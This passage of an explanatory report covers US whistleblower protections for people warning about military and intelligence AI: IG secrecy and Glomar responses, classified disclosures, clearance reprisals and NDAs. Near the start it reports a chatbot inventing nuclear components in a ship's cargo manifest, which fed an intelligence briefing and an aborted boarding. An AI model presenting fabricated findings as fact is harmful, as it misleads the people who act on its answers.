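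The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can also examine AI programmes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review the GAO published on 14 October. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each on a different one of DoD's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with DoD's six "Responsible AI" tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

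The review sampled only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, but officials told the auditors about risks that might never have come up in a reprisal case. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets come from a 2021 memo and are "not a department instruction". An employee who reports only that her project ignored the tenets may therefore have trouble showing that it violated a "rule", and she would do better to look for a binding directive that requires the same thing.

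### The senators' request

In September 2026 three senators asked for Inspector General investigations of two military operations in which AI may have contributed to serious mistakes. Lillis and Cohen (2026) had described one of them on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

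Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* gives more detail, drawing on CNN's reporting. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to assess the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot invented the nuclear components. Without checking the answer, the analyst used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence briefing. Commanders trusted the briefing and authorised an interception. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when someone called off the operation.

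The other incident was a US missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, reports that an analyst had recorded years earlier that the former naval site was now a school. But the software that held this note wasn't connected to the main target database, and planners kept using outdated imagery. On this account, a model may have done nothing wrong except process old data. Laws against reprisal can't do much when, as here, someone gives a warning but it never reaches the people who need it.

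Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Intelligence Committee, the Armed Services Committee and the defence appropriations subcommittee, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Reed announced the letter on 21 September, according to Targeted News Service. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that they asked for immediate investigations by the relevant IGs, more public disclosure of the findings, and a check for other significant, undisclosed failures in AI-assisted targeting. The senators relied on public reports and did not independently establish what had happened.

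They also asked Hegseth and Clayton to give the IGs unrestricted access. Hegseth has the power to block DoD IG investigations that involve sensitive operational plans or intelligence matters, and both incidents could involve these.

The senators' letter doesn't oblige an IG to act, and no IG seems to have responded publicly by late October. On 13 July, two months before the senators wrote, the DoW Office of Inspector General announced an evaluation of intelligence analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to reach and check their conclusions. The evaluation might cover the kind of error that produced the false report about the ship.

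FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that in late October Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia cited both incidents in a letter to President Trump about his own use of chatbots, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

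## Why do Inspectors General decline to confirm or deny an investigation?

An IG's office declines because confirming an investigation could expose the complainant, warn the people accused, or harm someone who did nothing wrong. It has to refuse even when there is no investigation, since otherwise people would take a refusal as confirmation. Federal law requires some of this secrecy, and the rest is office policy.

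If a reporter hears that the engineer has complained about losing her place on the drone-footage project and asks the DoD OIG about it, the office will probably refuse to confirm or deny that any such complaint or investigation exists.

### What the policies cover

*Public Affairs Program* (2015), the DoD OIG's instruction to its staff on dealing with the press, states that the office "does not confirm or deny the existence of, or comment on investigations". Staff must not comment on "allegations" either, so the policy covers complaints that nobody has begun to investigate. They can speak after a public arrest or indictment in a criminal case, or once the office issues its final report in an administrative investigation, such as a reprisal case. The office may have revised the instruction since 2015.

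The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has a narrower published policy. The office neither confirms nor denies an ongoing criminal investigation, but it will describe the scope or objectives of an ongoing audit. According to the archived *Frequently Asked Questions* page of the housing department's OIG (HUD OIG), employees can get no information during an investigation but can request copies of records afterwards.

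### Why the answer has to be the same every time

Suppose the DoD OIG told reporters whenever it was not investigating a company. A reporter asks on 1 March whether it is investigating the engineer's company, and the office says no. He asks again on 1 April and gets "no comment". Anyone who reads both stories can work out that the office opened a case in March. The engineer's manager removed only one person from the project that winter, so he also knows who complained.

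He now has time to prepare. He could delete messages, or write a staffing plan and backdate it to before her tests. He could also work out which of her colleagues are likely witnesses, as the Navy official at Crane did.

The manager may also be innocent. If he did sign a staffing plan before the tests, investigators will probably clear him, perhaps two years later. By then, anyone who has searched his name will have found a story about the investigation.

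So the office refuses to answer in every case, including those where nobody has complained. It is similarly careful with written requests. In a letter to John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, DoD OIG (2025) said that Congress has excluded certain law enforcement and national security records from the Freedom of Information Act. It added that every requester gets this notice, and that the notice does not indicate that such records "do, or do not, exist".

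### What the law requires

The Inspector General Act's confidentiality rule is narrower than the offices' policies. It protects a complaining employee's identity (a separate provision treats service members as employees for this purpose), but it doesn't forbid the IG from confirming that an investigation exists. An office could tell a reporter that it is examining targeting software across DoD without identifying anyone. But confirming an investigation into a tester's removal from a four-person team would come close to identifying the tester.

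The rule's exception for unavoidable disclosures is important in reprisal cases because investigators can hardly ask a manager why he moved the engineer without mentioning her. The Department of Defense's *DoD Hotline Program* (2017) lets the hotline's director dismiss a complaint if the complainant refuses to be identified and the office can't pursue the complaint without identifying her. A worker can therefore stay anonymous more easily when she asks for the software to be examined than when she asks for her job back.

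The rule is stricter for contractors' employees. Under section 4701 of the U.S. Code, the IG "may not respond to any inquiry or disclose any information" from or about a person alleging reprisal unless that person consents, the investigation requires it, or the Privacy Act or another federal law allows or requires the disclosure. The U.S. Code (2016) has the same prohibition for employees of other agencies' contractors.

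Read literally, this prohibition applies only if someone has alleged reprisal. It stops the IG from answering yes about the engineer, but it doesn't clearly stop the IG from answering no about a colleague who never complained. If it did answer no about the colleague, refusing to discuss the engineer would reveal that she had complained. Office policy therefore has to cover people who haven't complained, or the statute wouldn't protect her.

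The Privacy Act of 1974 protects the manager as well. It generally forbids an agency to disclose a record about a person without that person's written consent, if the agency keeps the record in a system that it searches by name or another personal identifier. The Act covers US citizens and permanent residents, who can sue over some violations. It has about a dozen exceptions, including disclosures to congressional committees and those that the Freedom of Information Act requires.

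Lawyers don't always agree on how the Act applies. In 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters that a general, Brett Sylvia, had failed three polygraph tests during a leak investigation that was still open. In CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*, two lawyers said this violated the Act, while a third disagreed and objected mainly to the use of unreliable evidence against Sylvia. One of the first two also pointed out that the statement revealed a pending investigation. An IG's office that confirmed a reprisal investigation of a named manager would face the same complaint.

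The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, subject to nine exemptions. Three of them matter most here:

- Exemption 6 covers personnel, medical and similar files, if releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy.
- Exemption 7(A) covers law enforcement records, if releasing them could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings. It generally stops applying once the proceedings are over.
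- Exemption 7(C) covers law enforcement records, if releasing them could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without good reason. This is easier to show than the harm in Exemption 6, and it can outlast the case.

Records of an inquiry into a manager's conduct aren't automatically "law enforcement" records. In *Bartko v. Department of Justice* (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many of these cases, rejected a blanket refusal by the Justice Department office that investigates the department's own lawyers. The department had not shown that all the requested records served a law enforcement purpose.

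The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. However, the Privacy Act bans the release of personal records unless an exception applies, such as when FOIA requires the release. If Exemption 6 or 7(C) applies, FOIA doesn't require the release, so the Privacy Act prohibits it unless another of its exceptions applies.

| Rule | Main effect | Does it forbid an IG to confirm an investigation? |
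|---|---|---|
| Inspector General Act, 5 U.S.C. 407(b) | Protects a complaining employee's identity | Only if confirming would identify the employee |
| 10 U.S.C. 4701 and 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Restrict replies about a contractor's employee who alleges reprisal | Yes, if the question is about that person and no exception applies |
| Privacy Act | Restricts disclosure of personal records | Often, if the question names someone |
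| Exemptions 6, 7(A) and 7(C) | Let an agency withhold records from a requester | Not by themselves |
| An office's press policy | Tells staff how to answer reporters | Yes, but the office can change it |

### The Glomar response

Lawyers call a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist a Glomar response. The name comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to try to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine, as ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* explains. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested records of the CIA's attempts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any.

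She sued, and a district judge ruled for the CIA after reading two classified affidavits in private. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), usually known as *Phillippi v. CIA*, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the CIA should first have justified its refusal in public, as fully as it could. The government dropped the refusal in 1977, after President Carter took office, according to the D.C. Circuit's later opinion in the same dispute, also titled *Phillippi v. CIA*.

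Courts continued to allow the Glomar response, though, and D.C. Circuit (2007) stated the modern rule in another case against the CIA. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if a FOIA exemption covers the fact of whether they exist. An IG's office usually relies on privacy, whereas the CIA relied on secrecy.

The main precedent on privacy is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press group wanted the FBI's criminal record on a businessman whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court held that Exemption 7(C) of the Freedom of Information Act protected the record. It reasoned that the Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that a private person's criminal history reveals little about that.

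Agencies also used this reasoning to avoid disclosing whether they had investigated someone at all. The animal rights group PETA asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, for records of any investigations into complaints about three named researchers at Auburn University. The D.C. Circuit (2014) upheld a Glomar response for any document that would reveal whether NIH had investigated the three. But according to Justia's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. National Institutes of Health* (2014), the court refused to let the response cover other documents PETA had requested that wouldn't reveal this. A reporter may therefore do better to request records of complaints about a piece of software than records about the manager who ran the project.

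A strong enough public interest can also override a refusal to confirm or deny. The D.C. Circuit (2011) considered a request from a Texas death-row prisoner who said that four other men had committed the murders he was convicted of. The FBI would not confirm or deny having records on three of them. According to a Justice Department summary, the court didn't accept that the men's privacy interest had faded in the quarter of a century since the murders. But it still reversed part of the lower court's ruling for the FBI, because it found that the public had a greater interest in knowing whether the FBI was withholding evidence that might support a condemned man's claim of innocence.

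Most requesters won't have a case like that. Under another Supreme Court decision, *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), someone seeking private information to expose official misconduct needs evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the misconduct might have happened. A requester interested in the engineer's project would have a stronger case with test results that managers had ignored than with a rumour that the software was bad.

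An agency can also lose the right to a Glomar response if the agency itself acknowledges the matter. The CIA lost a case over drone strikes for this reason, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013). In an earlier case, widespread news reports of a partnership between the National Security Agency and Google were not enough to defeat a Glomar response. President Trump's tweets about the FBI and the Justice Department were not enough either, because press reports had prompted them, according to FOIA Wiki.

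An agency may be able to decline to confirm an investigation even after another organisation involved has confirmed it. In the PETA case, the research centre at Auburn had acknowledged the NIH investigation in a letter. The lower court called this "at most, speculation on Auburn's behalf", according to a Justice Department summary. So if the engineer's employer tells a newspaper that investigators have interviewed its staff, the DoD OIG could still decline to confirm that there is an investigation.

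### When the public finds out anyway

Inspectors General often announce audits and evaluations when they begin. These reviews examine a programme, so an announcement needn't identify a complainant or accuse anyone. The DoD OIG announced its evaluation of AI for screening military recruits in this way. An engineer's warning could lead to a similar announcement while the office said nothing about her reprisal complaint.

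Published reports are another exception, though the DoD Office of Inspector General removes most names. The summaries on its web page refer to "the Complainant" and "Subject 1" but name companies and military units, so colleagues can often identify the people involved.

Complainants can also make their own complaints public. Luis Elizondo, a former DoD official, said that he had worked on a programme studying unidentified flying objects and that DoD had falsely denied it. He complained to the hotline in May 2021 and spoke publicly about his complaint. When Greenewald later requested the records by case number and Elizondo's name, DoD OIG confirmed that it had them instead of giving a Glomar response. Nearly 16 months after the request, it released 13 more pages with other people's names blacked out.

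A whistleblower who goes public gives up some of her own confidentiality, but not her manager's. Under the Department of Defense's 2017 hotline instruction, staff may disclose her identity if she has already told people outside the office that she filed the complaint. If she works for a contractor, the laws on contractor reprisals also don't protect her for talking to the press.

IGs also write to Congress, and their letters sometimes reach reporters. But the Justice Department opinion *Congressional Requests for Information From Inspectors General Concerning Open Criminal Investigations* holds that an IG must normally refuse to give Congress confidential information about an open criminal investigation. Reprisal cases are usually administrative, so this limit often won't apply to them.

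### The Social Security data complaint

One such letter revealed an investigation at the Social Security Administration in 2026. *The Washington Post* had seen the letter and the complaint behind it, according to Newsmax's summary of its reporting. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that a software engineer formerly at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had told colleagues he had two restricted databases. The databases held records on more than 500 million living and dead Americans. He allegedly wanted help moving data from a thumb drive to his own computer so that he could remove personal details and use the data at his new employer, a government contractor.

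The whistleblower filed the complaint in January. When the *Post* contacted the agency and the company that month, neither had heard of it. Both later said they had looked into the allegations and found no evidence to confirm them. An agency spokesman said the allegation had been "found to be false based on evidence and investigations by all involved".

He said this before the agency's IG office had begun its investigation. The acting IG then wrote to the leaders of four congressional committees about the complaint, and the *Post* reported on the letter. The IG's office also passed the complaint to the Government Accountability Office, whose spokeswoman confirmed that its own audit of access to Social Security data was continuing. She could confirm this because the audit doesn't depend on whether one engineer is guilty.

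The letter is good evidence that there was an investigation, but it doesn't show that the allegation was true. The engineer denied any wrongdoing through his lawyer, and the complaint didn't allege that he had succeeded in uploading the data to the company's systems.

### What the complainant learns

A complainant may learn only slightly more than a reporter does. The DoD Hotline sends an automatic reply. In the one Elizondo received, the office said it would contact him only if it needed more information, would not answer questions about the status of his complaint, and would tell him when it closed the case. He could then request the records.

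DoD OIG was once slightly more open. According to its archived 2016 page, *The Department of Defense Hotline*, complainants who had given their names could ask whether a case was open or closed. The office would not confirm to anonymous complainants that their complaint existed, because it could not check who was asking.

Statutes give people who file reprisal complaints further rights. If the office needs more than 180 days for a complaint from a contractor's engineer, it has to ask her to agree to an extension, so she learns that the case is still open. A service member should receive a progress notice after 180 days and every 180 days after that, with an estimate of the time remaining. But these rights apply only to the reprisal complaint. If the engineer also sent the hotline a warning about the software, she may hear nothing more about that warning until the office closes the case.

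A complainant's identity may still get out. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the DoD OIG's precautions, according to Whistleblower Network News. Unauthorised employees had been able to open restricted hotline records, and the guidance on complaints about the office's own staff lacked an instruction for investigators to avoid identifying complainants when interviewing the accused.

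POGO's *Top Commerce Watchdog Exposed a Whistleblower's Identity* (2023) reports that two leaders of the House science committee accused Peggy Gustafson, the Commerce Department's IG, of intentionally revealing a whistleblower's identity. The whistleblower had made allegations against Gustafson herself, and the committee was already investigating whether she had retaliated.

### Does silence hide inaction?

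An office that never discusses its cases can neglect them without outsiders noticing. The *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General FAQs* states that "No one is guaranteed an inquiry". If that office stops looking into a warning about a targeting model after a week, a reporter who asks about it will get the same answer as if ten investigators were working on it. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily judge whether a complaint that the Justice Department's OIG is inactive is fair.

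The offices can reply that the secrecy is temporary. The complainant learns when the case closes, anyone can request the records, and the office publishes some of its reports. IGs must also report to Congress twice a year. Those reports cover whistleblower retaliation, among other things, and closed investigations of senior officials that the IGs never made public.

This answer is reasonable for a dispute about someone's job, but it's weaker when the software is in use, because the final report may arrive years after the warning, as it did at Crane. The DoD OIG could meet most of this objection by announcing an evaluation of the software much sooner, without confirming anything about the engineer, but nobody can make it do so.

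A second objection is that silence lets an agency deny a problem without being contradicted, as the Social Security spokesman did until the letter became public. The DoD OIG press policy makes two exceptions. Staff may correct malicious misinformation that damages a person's character or professional reputation, and false information that could cause investors to lose confidence in a publicly traded company without good reason.

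The office could deny a false rumour of an investigation that sent an AI vendor's shares down, but neither exception would clearly apply if a DoD official falsely claimed that nobody had ever complained about the vendor's software. The policy has no exception for false reassurance about safety, which would matter most to an AI tester. Each exception also weakens the rule a little, because once the office has denied one rumour about a vendor, its refusal to discuss the next one will look like a confirmation.

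Secrecy about an investigation is hardest to defend when the accused are themselves responsible for oversight. In April 2021, a committee that investigates misconduct by IGs and their senior staff sent President Biden its findings on four current and former executives of the Federal Housing Finance Agency's OIG. Although the press covered the findings widely, the FDIC responded to a request for related records by refusing to confirm or deny that they existed (a Glomar response). Empower Oversight (2021), a group that supports whistleblowers, appealed.

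In a separate appeal to the IGs' joint council, Empower Oversight (2021) argued that staff had refused a request on privacy grounds without weighing the public interest in each document against the privacy of the people in it. The criticism is fair if staff did skip this step. Confirming an investigation does much less harm once its findings are in the newspapers, and the public has more reason to want details about people whose job is to investigate others.

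### Reading a refusal in a news story

When a news story reports that an IG's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, the refusal by itself is no evidence either way, because an office that follows its policy gives the same answer whether or not it has a case. The refusal also doesn't show that the office is hiding something, that it found the complaint credible, or that the agency's denial is correct.

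The rest of the story may contain better evidence. A case number shows only that the office logged a complaint. Elizondo's complaint had a number by the day after he filed it, when the hotline was still passing parts of the complaint to other units for review. A lawyer who says her client's complaint is "under investigation" may know of interviews or may have seen only the automatic reply. A letter from the IG to a congressional committee is much stronger evidence.

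It also helps to check what a reporter means by "investigation". Commerce OIG's *What to Expect* warns employees that the media tend to call any activity by the office an investigation, when it may be an audit of a whole programme. The DoD OIG usually announces unclassified evaluations, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it hasn't opened an evaluation of a model. But readers can't infer from this whether someone who tested that model has filed a reprisal complaint.

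## What changes when the AI work is classified or covered by a non-disclosure agreement?

A worker on a classified project can lawfully warn fewer people, and if someone punishes her for the warning, she often can't go to court. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) changes less, because a federal agency can't use one to stop her from reporting wrongdoing to an IG or Congress, though people who sign NDAs may not know that.

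### Who can receive a classified warning

The civil service statute protects a disclosure to anyone, even a journalist, unless a law specifically prohibits it or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. The Park Police chief could tell *The Washington Post* about accidents on a parkway because the information wasn't classified. If the engineer's test results were classified because her drone footage came from a secret sensor, she would have no protection for giving them to the newspaper, even if the software was about to get someone killed.

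A worker who gives national defence information to someone who isn't entitled to it can face up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act. Courts have generally not accepted a good motive as a defence. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who later worked for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gave a reporter classified documents about drone strikes. In 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

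If the engineer is a DoD civilian, she can take the same results to an IG or OSC and keep her protection. The statute also protects classified disclosures to Congress, only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. Footage from a secret sensor might well reveal them, so the IG is the safer choice.

A worker who reports classified information must send it by an approved secure route to someone with the right clearance. If she emails secret test data to the IG from her laptop at home, she gives her manager a legitimate reason to discipline her. She can avoid this by contacting the hotline without classified details and asking how to deliver the rest.

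### Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies

An NGA analyst who finds the same fault comes under 50 U.S.C. 3234. This section covers only some elements of the intelligence community, which had 17 in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3234* lists six agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, plus any that the President designates. The section also protects employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees, according to the U.S. Code.

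The law on intelligence staff has a short list of recipients. In the text that ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections* reproduces, they are:

- the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies;
- the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community;
- the head of the worker's own agency, or someone the head has designated;
- the agency's own IG;
- a congressional intelligence committee, or one of its members.

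The Armed Services Committees aren't on the list, though they oversee much of what DoD does with AI. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the section prohibits punishing a worker for lawfully giving information to Congress, which may help an analyst who has told the wrong committee. Ordinary supervisors aren't on the list either, but Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012, covers reports to supervisors in an employee's direct chain of command. An analyst who tells her team leader about a fault should still send the IG a copy.

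If an engineer at an intelligence agency is punished by her managers for reporting wrongdoing, she can complain to an Inspector General. She cannot sue under 50 U.S.C. § 3234, which leaves enforcement to the President. An engineer at an intelligence agency's contractor can't sue either, because the statute that lets other contractors' employees sue excludes work for intelligence agencies.

### Urgent concerns

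The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a route for sending serious complaints to Congress through an IG. It is open to employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, and the complaint has to raise an "urgent concern". This means one of three things:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity that involves classified information;
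- a false statement to Congress, or deliberate withholding of information from Congress, on an important fact about an intelligence activity;
- reprisal, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern.

A difference of opinion about public policy, such as an analyst's view that NGA relies too much on AI, is not an urgent concern. The analyst probably does have one if NGA told the intelligence committees that its model finds nine out of ten vehicles when officials had already seen tests in which it found only six.

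The IG has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the IG sends it to the head of the agency, who has 7 calendar days to forward it to the intelligence committees with any comments. So Congress should receive a credible complaint within about three weeks.

If the IG doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the analyst can go to the committees herself. But she must first give the agency head, through the IG, a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to contact the committees. She must also get and follow the agency head's directions on how to do so securely. The Act sets no comparable deadline for the agency head to give those directions.

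The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 didn't forbid reprisal. That protection came later, with Presidential Policy Directive 19 and a 2014 statute. The Act's deadlines for sending complaints to Congress are also hard to enforce. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, which the Inspector General had found credible and urgent. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it wasn't an urgent concern. Congress received the complaint only after its existence became public.

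### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A more recent complaint stalled at the stage that has no deadline. In May 2025 a whistleblower complained to the Intelligence Community IG about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes two allegations: that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes", and that an intelligence agency's lawyer had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

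The acting IG, Tamara Johnson, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but at first she couldn't tell whether they were. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she wrote that the allegation about restricting the report did not appear credible and that she still couldn't assess the allegation about the crime. Mark Greenblatt, a former IG who once chaired the IGs' joint council, later vouched for her independence in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter* (2026), though he said he didn't know the facts of the case.

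The whistleblower chose to go directly to the intelligence committees and so needed security guidance from Gabbard's office. The IG's office asked for that guidance at least once a month from June. Christopher Fox, who became IG in October, said that Gabbard's general counsel blamed the delay partly on "complexity in the classification". When Fox met Gabbard in December, she told him she had been unaware of the problem and promised to provide the guidance as soon as practicable.

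The party leaders in both chambers of Congress and the heads of the intelligence committees saw the complaint in early February 2026, a day after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence and nearly eight months after Johnson's memo. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said he still had no guidance on sharing the complaint with the full committees. He also said officials had raised executive privilege, which suggested to him that the matter involved the White House. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said after reading the complaint that both its contents and the delay concerned him.

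Gabbard's office had a plausible reason to be careful. Fox called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint, and officials would ordinarily describe such a report to those leaders only in person. The delay doesn't show that either allegation was true. But the complaint was about Gabbard, her own office had to provide the guidance, and nothing required it to act quickly. If the complaint had been about a faulty targeting model, the military could have used the model for those eight months.

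A bill in the U.S. Congress would limit sharing an intelligence whistleblower's complaint with anyone named in the complaint. That might reduce the risk of reprisal, but someone would still have to tell the whistleblower how to deliver the complaint.

### Losing a security clearance

A manager can end an engineer's career on classified AI projects without firing her. If she loses her clearance, she can't open her own test data, and her employer may have no other work for her.

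Courts will rarely help a worker who loses a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) may not review the merits of a clearance decision. If an agency fires an engineer for having no clearance, the Board can check whether her job needed one and whether the agency followed its procedures, but not whether she deserved to lose it. Tully Legal's *Court Denies Judicial Review in Security Clearance Revocation Discrimination Case* describes a 2024 decision, *Lee v. Garland*, in which a court applied *Egan* even to claims of race discrimination and First Amendment violations.

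Directive 19 and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) partly fill this gap by forbidding officials to take away a clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure. The U.S. Code's *Security clearances* section defines "agency" to include executive agencies and military departments, so the statute's protection extends beyond intelligence employees. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a page on the IGs' shared website, tells employees to take these complaints to their agency's OIG. A DoD civilian who lost both her project and her clearance might therefore need to complain to OSC about the project and to the DoD OIG about the clearance. ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* says the IG must look into the facts of a clearance complaint.

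A worker who alleges that she lost her security clearance in reprisal can also appeal to her agency. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code requires procedures that let such workers keep their "government employment status" during the appeal, as far as practicable, provided they haven't disclosed classified information unlawfully. A contractor's engineer has no government employment to keep, so her company could lay her off while she waits. The statute generally doesn't allow workers to appeal a suspension of a year or less if it was imposed for an investigation. For someone on a two-year appointment, a year-long suspension could be nearly as bad as a revocation.

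After the agency's own process, a whistleblower can ask the Intelligence Community Inspector General (IG) for an external review. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3236* shows that this review covers both clearance reprisals and the personnel actions that section 3234 prohibits. The IG decides whether to convene a panel of three IGs, which has 270 days to finish. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the agency head has 90 days to consider the recommendation and report back but can reject it.

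| Worker | Reprisal | Who reviews it | Right to sue over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA analyst | Dismissal or transfer | An IG, then possibly an external panel | None under section 3234 |
| NGA contractor's engineer | Dismissal or transfer | An IG, then possibly an external panel | None under section 3234 |
| Any federal employee with a clearance | Loss of the clearance | The agency and an IG, then possibly an external panel | None over the merits of the decision |
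| DoD contractor's engineer, outside intelligence work | Dismissal or transfer | DoD OIG, then the agency head | Yes, under 10 U.S.C. 4701 |

### Two clearance cases

In October 2024, DoD OIG announced that it had substantiated a complaint from the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group at Fort Meade, Maryland. The complainant had said at a meeting that a Navy official was misrepresenting a mission-readiness status. In two other disclosures, he alleged that she had abused her discretion in how she treated him. She then recommended that DoD revoke his eligibility for classified information.

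The office held that his claim about readiness wasn't protected because he had no reasonable basis for believing it. He won on the other two disclosures. The official couldn't meet the clear and convincing standard because her recommendation contained inaccuracies and she had a motive to retaliate. The readiness claim is the one most like an AI tester's report that software doesn't work, so its failure gives testers some reason for caution.

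DoD's clearance office revoked his access, but restored it after reading his rebuttal. Because his access was already back, the DoD OIG recommended no remedy for him. It did recommend that the Secretary of the Navy consider disciplining the official, who had retired.

The other complainant had reported matters relating to unidentified anomalous phenomena, the government's term for UFOs. On 29 August 2022 a clearance office put him on paid leave and told him it intended to revoke his access, which it did that December. The DoD OIG closed his case in February 2025 without substantiating reprisal. The Black Vault obtained a heavily redacted report on the case, which doesn't name him.

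All four of his disclosures were protected, but the DoD OIG found that they hadn't contributed to the August notice, which followed findings that he had committed misconduct. By the time the office made its final decision to revoke his access, its staff knew he claimed to be a whistleblower. Some were baffled ("where is whistle blowing?!!!", one wrote), and someone delayed the revocation letter because of how it would look. The DoD OIG still found clear and convincing evidence that the office would have revoked his access without the disclosures.

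The cases differ mainly in where the allegations against the complainant came from. The Navy official wrote the recommendation herself after the complainant had accused her, and she made errors in it. In the other case, separate findings of misconduct led to the revocation, and the DoD OIG saw no sign that the clearance office treated the complainant worse than employees who weren't whistleblowers. That is a good reason to reach a different result, but outsiders can't check it properly because the government withheld another 44 pages in full and redacted much of the description of his alleged misconduct.

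He lost the reprisal case but regained his clearance. An appeals board heard him on 9 January 2023 and unanimously restored it, more than two years before the DoD OIG closed its investigation. One official estimated that such boards overturn about a third of revocations. After the board's decision, he still didn't immediately regain access to the compartmented programmes, which need separate approval. Someone in his position would do better to answer the charges without waiting for the IG.

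### The notice that federal agreements must contain

People with clearances sign lifelong nondisclosure agreements, but Congress has limited their effect. Section 743 of the 2026 appropriations act, as quoted in NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), bars agencies from spending money to implement or enforce an agreement that lacks a prescribed notice. Under the notice, the agreement doesn't alter employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing or danger to an Inspector General or the Office of Special Counsel, or to use any other whistleblower protection. The laws on classified information still apply, so the notice doesn't allow anyone to give secrets to the press.

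The National Security Agency (NSA) often left the notice out. In August 2026 its IG's office reported on five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that the agency had written itself. One had some language about whistleblowers, though not the current required text, and four had none. One of those four was for people "performing system testing and certification of testing materials", which could include software testers, though it may refer to examinations instead. The notice was also missing from five other documents that implied a duty of secrecy but were not labelled NDAs, and from the template for electronic agreements that give staff access to specially restricted programmes.

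There may be more, because NSA had no central office for these agreements and couldn't give the investigators a complete list. The IG's office had already warned NSA about possible violations after an inquiry from Senator Chuck Grassley, and later found that NSA hadn't made the necessary changes.

The practical harm is hard to judge. New NSA employees also sign two standard government forms that both contain the correct notice, and staff take whistleblower training every year. But someone who joins a restricted AI programme by clicking through an electronic form might reasonably believe that its terms are final. NSA accepted all three recommendations, including one to revise every agreement it has written.

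Other agencies have had similar problems. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-Gag Clauses* led to new guidance at the NRC in April 2025. Accounting Today's *IRS urged to do more to protect whistleblowers despite NDA* describes a review of the IRS.

### The proposed government-wide agreement

Ray Limon, a former government lawyer and personnel official, told NPR that most civil servants have never signed an NDA (*To stop leaks, the Trump administration wants federal workers to sign NDAs*, 2026). In May 2026 OPM proposed a standard one for new and existing employees. OPM's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) covers non-public information about agency operations, personnel and procurement, and "sensitive, pre-decisional or deliberative material". A test report that officials read before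 deciding whether to field a model would easily fall within those terms.

OPM maintains that the agreement adds no new restrictions and preserves whistleblowers' rights. Each agency could decide whether to use it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, defended the agreement in Kupor (2026), *A well-functioning organization*, arguing that every organisation needs candid internal discussion and that freedom-of-information law already recognises this. But that law lets an agency withhold a document from a requester, and doesn't settle whether the agency may punish an employee who reveals wrongdoing.

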